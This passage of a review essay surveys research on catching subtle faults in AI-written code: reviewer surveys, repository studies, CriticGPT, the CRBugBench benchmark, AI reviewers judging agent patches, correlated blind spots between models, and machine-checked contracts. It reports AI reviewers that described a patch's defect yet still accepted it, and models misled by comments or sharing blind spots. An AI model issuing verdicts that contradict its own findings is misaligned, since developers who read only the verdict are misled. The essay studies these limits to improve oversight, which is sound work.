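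Participants' comments suggest that knowing code is machine-written could help reviewers by making them question odd lines they would excuse in a colleague's work. A game developer said that if a person had written strangely complex code, there was probably a reason for it, but the same code from an AI would immediately look strange. This suspicion may not help reviewers find subtle errors, though, because those are usually in lines that don't look odd.

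### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe a much bigger difference than the label experiments found. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had experience with both code review and AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matched questions about changes written by people and changes written by AI:

| Answer | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
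|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Among respondents, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, and 64.9% said they initially trusted those changes less. They were also less willing to accept test coverage as enough, and more likely to say they would rewrite part of the logic to check it.

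Reviewers who do all this should catch more subtle errors. Working through critical cases, for example, would lead a reader to try 30 items in `page_count`. But these reviewers were describing their own habits, and answering the same questions about both kinds of change may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. They may also have overstated their care, since people in the eye-tracking study claimed a thoroughness that their eye movements didn't show.

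Even if reviewers sincerely follow a rule to block changes when in doubt, the rule helps only when they have a doubt; otherwise, they catch a fault only by luck. A reviewer may be twice as ready to block an AI-written change and still approve `n // size + 1` because nothing about the line worried them.

The findings of the survey and Singh's experiment may also both be right, because Singh's participants judged a small revision, while survey respondents were asked about whole pull requests. Much of the respondents' concern was about who would answer for the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, found that they did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. Their willingness to review it depended on whether it was limited in scope, came with a rationale that fitted the project, and had a person behind it who would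 respond to questions and maintain the code, all of which could be true of a pull request with an off-by-one error.

Reviewers can apply special caution only if they know that a change is AI-written, and most projects don't require authors to tell them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who looked for AI policies in the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. They found policies in 118, and 51% of those required disclosure, which is about 60 repositories, or 6% of the total.

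### What the records of real reviews show

Public repositories record what reviewers wrote but not which faults they missed. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of a change, from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about code from AI agents than about code from people.

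This finding rests on much less data than the total suggests. AI agents started more than half of the conversations, and only 6,519 (2.3%) began with a person reviewing an agent's code. Zhong and colleagues also identified the author by the account that opened the pull request, so they counted AI-generated code as human-written if a developer submitted it under their own name. This would probably make the two kinds of code look more alike than they are.

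Extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code had more problems, or that the agents misunderstood the comments. Reviewers can also add rounds just by telling agents to fix things, since each instruction and reply makes the conversation longer.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that people do give agents many such orders. They compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories, which removes some of the differences between projects:

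| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Had a person take part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Had only people as reviewers (share of those reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Share of human comments that instructed an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in reviews equally often whoever had written the code, but they discussed agents' changes less. Excluding instructions to agents and other automated tools, people wrote about 1.4 comments on each agent's pull request and 2.4 on each person's, which is about 40% fewer on the agents' changes. We calculated these averages from the counts that Duma and colleagues report, using only pull requests where at least one person took part.

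Reviewers may have read the agents' code less carefully, but the data do not establish this. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which are weak evidence of careful reading, and people may exchange more of these with a colleague than with a machine. An AI reviewer may also have raised a problem first, leaving the person nothing to add. The study did not control for the size or complexity of the changes, and its data would not show that a reviewer had read everything if they approved without commenting.

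Zhong's finding of longer conversations is compatible with Duma's finding of fewer comments, because Zhong measured how long a conversation lasted once a person had started one, while Duma counted comments over whole pull requests. Reviewers might start fewer conversations about agents' code but need more rounds to settle each one.

Results also differ between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 matched ones by people. Pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent, which shares its name with the older model, had fewer commits (saved sets of changes) than the matched human ones. Those from two other agents, Devin and Copilot, had more, perhaps because developers had to revise the agents' work. An average over all agents would hide this difference and depend on which agents were common in the sample.

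### A company where AI came to write most of the changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

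Each AI-labelled change got slightly more attention than other changes, which fits what reviewers report doing. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, though some of that time may have been spent waiting rather than reading. AI-labelled changes were as likely as other changes to get a human review and went through no more rounds of revision.

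Across the company, however, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. If the company had 100 pull requests before the increase and 310 after it, the number with a human comment would rise from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review would rise from 11 to about 99. The company relied on AI reviewers to fill the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

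An experiment on labels can't measure whether code gets reviewed at all, because every participant reviews the code they are given. At this company, whether anyone reviewed a change probably mattered more than whether its label made the reviewer a little more careful. The AI-labelled changes were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41 for the others. Larger changes are not always more complex, but if these were more complex, Singh's result suggests that reviewers would have accepted more of the faults in them.

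### Do more fixes follow AI-written changes?

If more faults were getting through review, developers should have more to fix afterwards. He and colleagues checked whether the author of each change merged after June 2025 opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after other changes by the same author in the same month, against a base rate of 45.5%.

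This doesn't necessarily show that the AI-written changes had more faults, because a developer might use AI mostly in busy weeks. Any change made in a busy week is likely to be followed by more work of every kind, including unrelated bug fixes.

To check for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with new features in place of fixes. This is a placebo test, which uses an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect. A fault in Monday's change gives the developer a reason to write a fix on Wednesday, but not a new feature. If faults caused the extra fixes, only fixes should have increased. But new features also followed AI-labelled changes more often, by 4.8 points.

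Most of the increase in fixes is therefore what we would expect if developers were busier. Subtracting one figure from the other leaves 0.5 points. He and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.3 points after 7 days (p = 0.78) and 0.6 points after 14 days (p = 0.63), so there is no clear excess of fixes.

The test would not have detected a small excess, though. A p-value of 0.78 for a difference of 0.3 points implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the data are consistent with anything from 1.8 points fewer repairs to 2.4 points more. The comparison can't rule out two extra faulty changes in every hundred, which would matter to many teams.

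The placebo test also works only if the researchers could tell fixes from features, which they did mainly by title. If a developer repairs a half-working feature and gives the repair a title that sounds like new work, it is counted as a feature and the fault is hidden. The researchers could also classify the titles of 78% of AI-labelled changes, compared with 63% of the others. Developers who used AI for one change may well have used it for the next, so clearer titles could account for part of the rise in both fixes and features.

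Changes were also only loosely linked to later fixes. The data did not show which files a fix touched, so a fix could count even if it repaired something unrelated. If a colleague repaired the fault, the fix did not count. The AI label was not assigned at random either, and developers may have given AI the safer work.

At the same company, however, the researchers estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold between early 2025 and April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out problems that emerge more slowly.

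This method is most likely to miss subtle errors. Developers write a fix only after someone notices a problem, and a fault that stays dormant for a month falls outside both the 7-day and the 14-day window. If `page_count` occasionally adds an empty page to the end of a list, users may never report it, and the faulty change will look as good in the data as a correct one.

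## Tools and AI reviewers that help find the errors

A reviewer who would miss the fault in `page_count` could get help from a tool that points to doubtful code or shows what the code does, or from an AI reviewer that looks for faults itself. Researchers know much more about how many faults AI reviewers find than about whether the other aids help people find them.

### Highlights and live values

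In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested whether highlighting uncertain tokens helps, with 30 programmers and three short Python problems. Codex, an early OpenAI model, had written an imperfect solution to each problem. One solution converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer.

The researchers compared plain code with two kinds of highlighting. One marked the tokens with the lowest generation probability, and the other marked the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit. To predict the edits, they first had nine other programmers correct the solutions, with six working on each. If three of the six changed a token, its predicted chance of needing an edit was 50%.

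Programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits when highlights marked the code they were likely to edit. Highlighting code with a low generation probability was no better than no highlighting. In one example, it marked a harmless function name, while the actual error was a `1` that should have been `-1`.

The successful highlights were based on edits by people who had already corrected the same code, so they nearly gave away where the errors were. A tool for new code would have to learn from edits to other programs, and would probably be less accurate. The method also counted only tokens that people had changed, deleted or commented out, so there may be no token to highlight when the fix is to add something, such as the computer's own name in `is_local`.

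Another aid runs the code on an example while the programmer reads it, and displays the values beside each line. For 30 items at 10 a page, a reader of `page_count` would see that `n // size` is 3 but the function returns 4, one page too many. In a 2024 experiment with 17 programmers, Ferdowsi and colleagues found that live values could reduce both misplaced trust in generated code and misplaced distrust of it. The group was small, and the benefit depends on the example, because with 25 items every value is correct and the error doesn't show.

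### Reviewing a large change in layers

Both of these aids are for short pieces of code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of reviewing agents' changes to many files, designed with professional developers. In the first workshop, 17 developers listed 64 problems and voted on which groups were dangerous. The trust group received 12 of the 17 votes. One complaint was that agents present their riskiest code the same way as their safest, so reviewers can't tell where to spend their time.

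The resulting design has three levels:

- **Overview:** diagrams of the change and a guided explanation of it.
- **Files:** a risk rating for each file and line, which is higher if developers have rarely changed it, and an AI "judge" that marks possible problems with traffic lights.
- **Snippets:** the change divided into chunks, which are the smallest sets of edits that can go in together without breaking the build or the tests.

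Forty-three practitioners watched an animated demonstration and filled in a survey. The researchers received 97 responses but discarded 54 that a language model seemed to have written. On average, respondents rated the overview 3.5 out of 5, the files 3.7 and the snippets 3.9, and 63% expected reviews to take less effort than with their current tools. Nobody used the design to look for errors, so its effect on detection is unknown.

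Dividing a change into chunks could help, because reviewers comment less on each file in a large change. The risk ratings are based on little information when an agent creates a new file, because the file has no history. The judge is also a language model, and a green light on a faulty file could lead a reviewer to skip it.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and uses the ratings in training. If the contractors miss errors, training can reward faulty code. In 2024 the company trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that would help them catch these errors.

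In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, mostly on planted errors. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The contractors then rated several critiques of the faulty code. The researchers used these ratings to build a model that scored critiques, and they trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well.

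They tested it on other planted bugs and on natural errors that an earlier contractor had pointed out. People found the natural errors easier to spot, as expected, since a person had already caught each one. The planted bugs were also more severe on average.

The contractors who competed with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. They rank gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular libraries second and the difficulty of the bugs third. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human one more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for natural errors.

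Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. On the natural errors, the three arrangements compared as follows:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and quibbles |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Contractor and CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug but also more likely to contain a false claim. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of CriticGPT's critiques, much like moving the criterion in signal detection theory. Teams of people working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone at similar coverage, so the people added some ability to tell real bugs from invented ones. They mostly deleted CriticGPT's comments and only occasionally added their own.

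All the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the false claims were extra complaints about faulty code. The results don't measure how often CriticGPT would object to correct code.

The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem and a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, the rating dropped substantially in 24% of cases. Second contractors who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. Part of this difference could arise because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

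### When people read the AI's review first

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a study of 29 participants, all but one of them working developers. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Going by the reported percentages, about 14 were functional faults, such as a converter that treated hexadecimal numbers as base 8 instead of base 16. The rest were issues such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

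Developers reviewed some programs without help and others starting from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as the work of an AI. There were 24 reviews in each condition:

| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Problems reported per review (mean) | Different lines commented on, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
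| No AI review | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers with these reviews reached only 50%, and they mostly commented on places GPT-4 had already flagged. If they had kept GPT-4's findings and found half of the remaining problems, they would have reached about 71%, but that is probably too much to expect, since the problems GPT-4 missed may also have been hard for people.

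The additional comments were often minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted ones averaged 2.2, the extra ones people found on their own 1.8, and GPT-4's extra ones 1.6. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on the planted problems. Within the margin of error, GPT-4's review could have either halved or doubled the odds of finding one.

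Even the complete review saved no time, since the developers still had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. People would then still look for errors independently, though developers may not like this arrangement. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, and developers generally preferred an AI review at the start to an assistant they could consult on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

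Companies often judge an AI reviewer by how many of its comments developers act on. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-4 reviewer at Beko, a home appliance maker. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend differed between projects.

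A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that an AI reviewer finds serious faults. The developers in Tufano's experiment also kept most of GPT-4's comments, but they found no more of the planted problems. Acceptance may vary a lot with the tool and setting. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests, and judged that just 40% or so of the issues raised only by ChatGPT were meaningful.

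### CRBugBench

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how many real bugs recent reviewers find without human help. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, appeared in October 2026 and contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the changes were merged, and people reported and fixed the other half afterwards.

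For the bugs fixed afterwards, the researchers had to find the change that introduced each one. If a developer repairs `page_count` by replacing the line `return n // size + 1`, Git can show which earlier change last touched that line, and the researchers can then look up the pull request that contained it. That change may only have tidied the line, so they had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the old lines had really introduced the bug. They examined 40 of the final bugs by hand, including some caught before merging, and judged that 37 were real and detectable from the available information.

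The method starts from lines that the fix changed or deleted, so it can't trace a bug when the fix only adds code. Missed edge cases are often fixed this way, so they are probably under-represented among the bugs found after merging.

Each review agent received the project, the change and its description, but was not told that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether any finding described the known bug.

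The best agent used Claude Opus 5. Its first five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards, or 71.9% overall. Opus 4.6, a model five months older, found 47.7%. An Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

Much of this progress came from longer reviews, as these averages over the two halves of the benchmark show:

| Model | Bug in first finding | In first three | In first five | Findings per review |
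|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 36% | 47% | 48% | 2.3 |
| Opus 5 | 42% | 63% | 72% | 6.3 |

The improvement is 6 points instead of 24 if a developer reads only the first finding. Opus 4.6 usually stopped after two or three findings, while Opus 5 continued past that and often found the bug. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so it doesn't show how many of the additional findings would waste a developer's time. A finding that doesn't match the known bug could still be correct.

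Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the agent together would catch 82.1%. The researchers took half of their bugs from human reviews, so the 50% is a result of the study's design and not a human detection rate. The 82.1% adds the agent's catches to the human ones. Tufano's results suggest that people who read the agent's review first would find fewer bugs by themselves, which would lower the total.

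Agents did worse on larger changes. When the number of changed lines was one standard deviation higher, on a logarithmic scale, the odds of detection were 41% lower. That would reduce a detection rate of 72% to about 60%. Changes that mixed code with tests or configuration were also harder. Bug fixes were harder too, perhaps because the agents focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke.

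Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to find. By the paper's estimate, an agent that found 70% of them would find only about 47% of otherwise similar bugs that required it to run the code, read other files or know more about the project.

This partly explains the results on private code. The researchers built 800 more tasks from two large repositories at one company, and performance on these tasks fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this accounts for just a fifth of the performance gap. The private code may also have required more specialist knowledge. The models may have seen some of the open-source projects, and even the later bug fixes, in training.

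Most failures happened after the agent had opened the right file. Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%. People in Smith's eye-tracking study also often looked at the faulty line and moved on. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of their steps.

Comments in the code sometimes misled the models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a comment and the pull request's description stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but all the models accepted it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the correct example and checked the rest of the file against it.

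### Wrong patches that pass the tests

An AI reviewer that blocks faulty changes has to give a verdict as well as a list of findings. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this in November 2026 with three Claude 5.5 models. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to block faulty changes.

The models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written to resolve reported issues in Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers used stricter tests and their own checks and classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could run code, and they reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering.

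| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 |

For Opus, these counts give a d′ of about 1.1 at low effort and 1.7 at high effort, though the values are rough because there were only two false alarms. Opus therefore became better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, and did not just object more often. Almost all of the improvement came between low and medium effort.

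Even at high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, using Opus to filter them would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted from about 17% to 9%.

Across all models and settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch, and 111 of these described the defect that made the patch wrong but still accepted it. A developer who read only the verdict would miss the defect.

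Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 assess whether the original issue required the behaviour that each stricter test checked. It answered no for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, was unsure about 14, and found a clear requirement for only six. Opus at high effort had accepted one of those six. So 45% may greatly overstate how often the reviewer was mistaken, but six patches are far too few for a better estimate. Without the 32 doubtful patches, high effort no longer had a statistically clear advantage over low effort for any model.

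Having seen the official fix in training did not seem to help Opus reject wrong patches. For 38 of 67 issues, Opus could write every new line of the official fix from the issue text alone. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled and 31% for issues whose fix it partly recalled. Perhaps a wrong patch looks right when it resembles a remembered fix, though the well-remembered issues may also have been harder to review.

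### Shared blind spots

If one AI reviewer misses 30% of faults, adding a second one that also misses 30% could help a lot or not at all. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 9% of the faults. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, with a miss rate of *m* for each reviewer and a correlation of *r* between their misses, the share that both miss is

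m² + r · m(1 − m)

With *m* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5, that is 19.5%.

In Shen's data, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, including 22 that Opus also rejected. Together they rejected 34, whereas two independent reviewers with the same rejection rates would have rejected about 42. The correlation between their misses is about 0.57. Their misses may be correlated because both are Claude models, but any two reviewers will tend to agree if some patches are harder than others or have doubtful labels.

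*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, March 2026) argues that the problem could be worse when the reviewer resembles the model that wrote the code. In the paper's tests, Claude found every textbook boundary error but missed some errors that broke specialist conventions. In the first attempt at the specialist errors, the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman then removed these statements and reran the reviews. The only fault that Claude never found was in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points. In all five runs, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the method correct.

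A further experiment gave five new faults to four AI reviewers. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, so the reviewers came from three model families. The table gives the number of times each found the fault in five runs:

| Code with a planted fault | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
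| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function required 45 minutes of reserve fuel for jets and 30 for piston aircraft, which reverses the rule. Claude said in every run that the swapped figures were the official ones. Gemini caught the mistake each time, so a reviewer from another company would have helped. With the diagnosis codes, changing the reviewer made no difference, because none of the models applied the rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis.

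Zietsman chose the handful of faults in these experiments to test the idea, so the percentages mean little outside them. Small hints in the code also affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-trading fault in all five runs when the code included an unused import, but in two after Zietsman removed it.

In CRBugBench, combining reviews from different models did not help more than combining reviews from one model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 57% of the bugs by itself. The rate rose to 61% when an agent combined three of its reviews, and to 60% when the three reviews came from different OpenAI and Anthropic models. The combining agent could have discarded correct findings in both cases, but this is still evidence against expecting much from model variety alone.

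Blind spots probably depend on why the author model made the mistake. A model that lacked the fuel rule when it wrote the function will still lack it when reviewing. If it can handle exact multiples but failed to while writing, a review gives it another chance to catch the error, especially if it runs the code. CriticGPT, for example, was built from GPT-4 and still found errors in ChatGPT's code. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to compare how well equally capable models find natural errors in their own code and in each other's. Zietsman cites several studies of related problems but none that tested a model reviewing code in this way without an outside reference.

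A different reviewer also can't supply a requirement that nobody wrote down, because the code alone doesn't show what it was meant to do. Zietsman therefore recommends writing requirements as examples that a program can run, such as "a list of 10 items at 5 a page has 5 items on the last page". These examples caught all the planted faults in the experiments, but the person who wrote the examples knew what the faults were, which made the task much easier than the one the AI reviewers had.

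### Proofs and what they leave open

An example covers one input, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover all of them. The programmer writes a contract that states what must be true before and after a function runs, and a program called a prover tries to show mathematically that the code always keeps to it. A contract for `page_count` could look like this:

```
before:  n >= 0 and size > 0
after:   result * size >= n
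         (result - 1) * size < n
```

The first postcondition requires enough pages to hold all the items, and the second requires that one page fewer would be too few. For 30 items at 10 a page, the faulty function returns 4. Since (4 − 1) × 10 is 30, which is not less than 30, the code breaks the contract and the proof fails. The correct formula satisfies both conditions for every valid input. Because the proof must cover all of those inputs, catching the fault does not depend on which test values are chosen.

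A proof can only catch errors that its contract rules out. If the programmer had left out the contract's last line, the faulty function would pass, because `n // size + 1` always gives enough pages. The proof would be valid, but users would still see an empty page.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025), 25 programmers had up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language with built-in contracts. A prover checked each attempted repair. Ten programmers could ask GPT-4o mini for help, and the other 15 had no AI. The group without AI solved more tasks, and some people with AI spent a long time following wrong advice. The groups were small and the model is far behind current ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI help today. Bad advice could still waste a programmer's time, but the prover would reject a wrong repair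 even if it looked plausible.

In one task, the fault was in a contract that allowed a clock program's `set_hour` function to accept 24, although hours run from 0 to 23. The prover could detect this because another contract required the hour to stay below 24. If both contracts had allowed 24, the proof could have succeeded despite the error.

A proof that code meets its contract lets a reviewer focus more on the contract and less on the code. This saves the most effort when the contract is much simpler than the program. A fast sorting program can be long and intricate, but its contract only has to specify that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. For `page_count`, however, the contract is longer than the function. If a model writes both, it can also omit the same case from both.

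The contract for `page_count` also allows only 0 pages for an empty list. If the site's owner wants one blank page there, the prover will approve a program that does the wrong thing.
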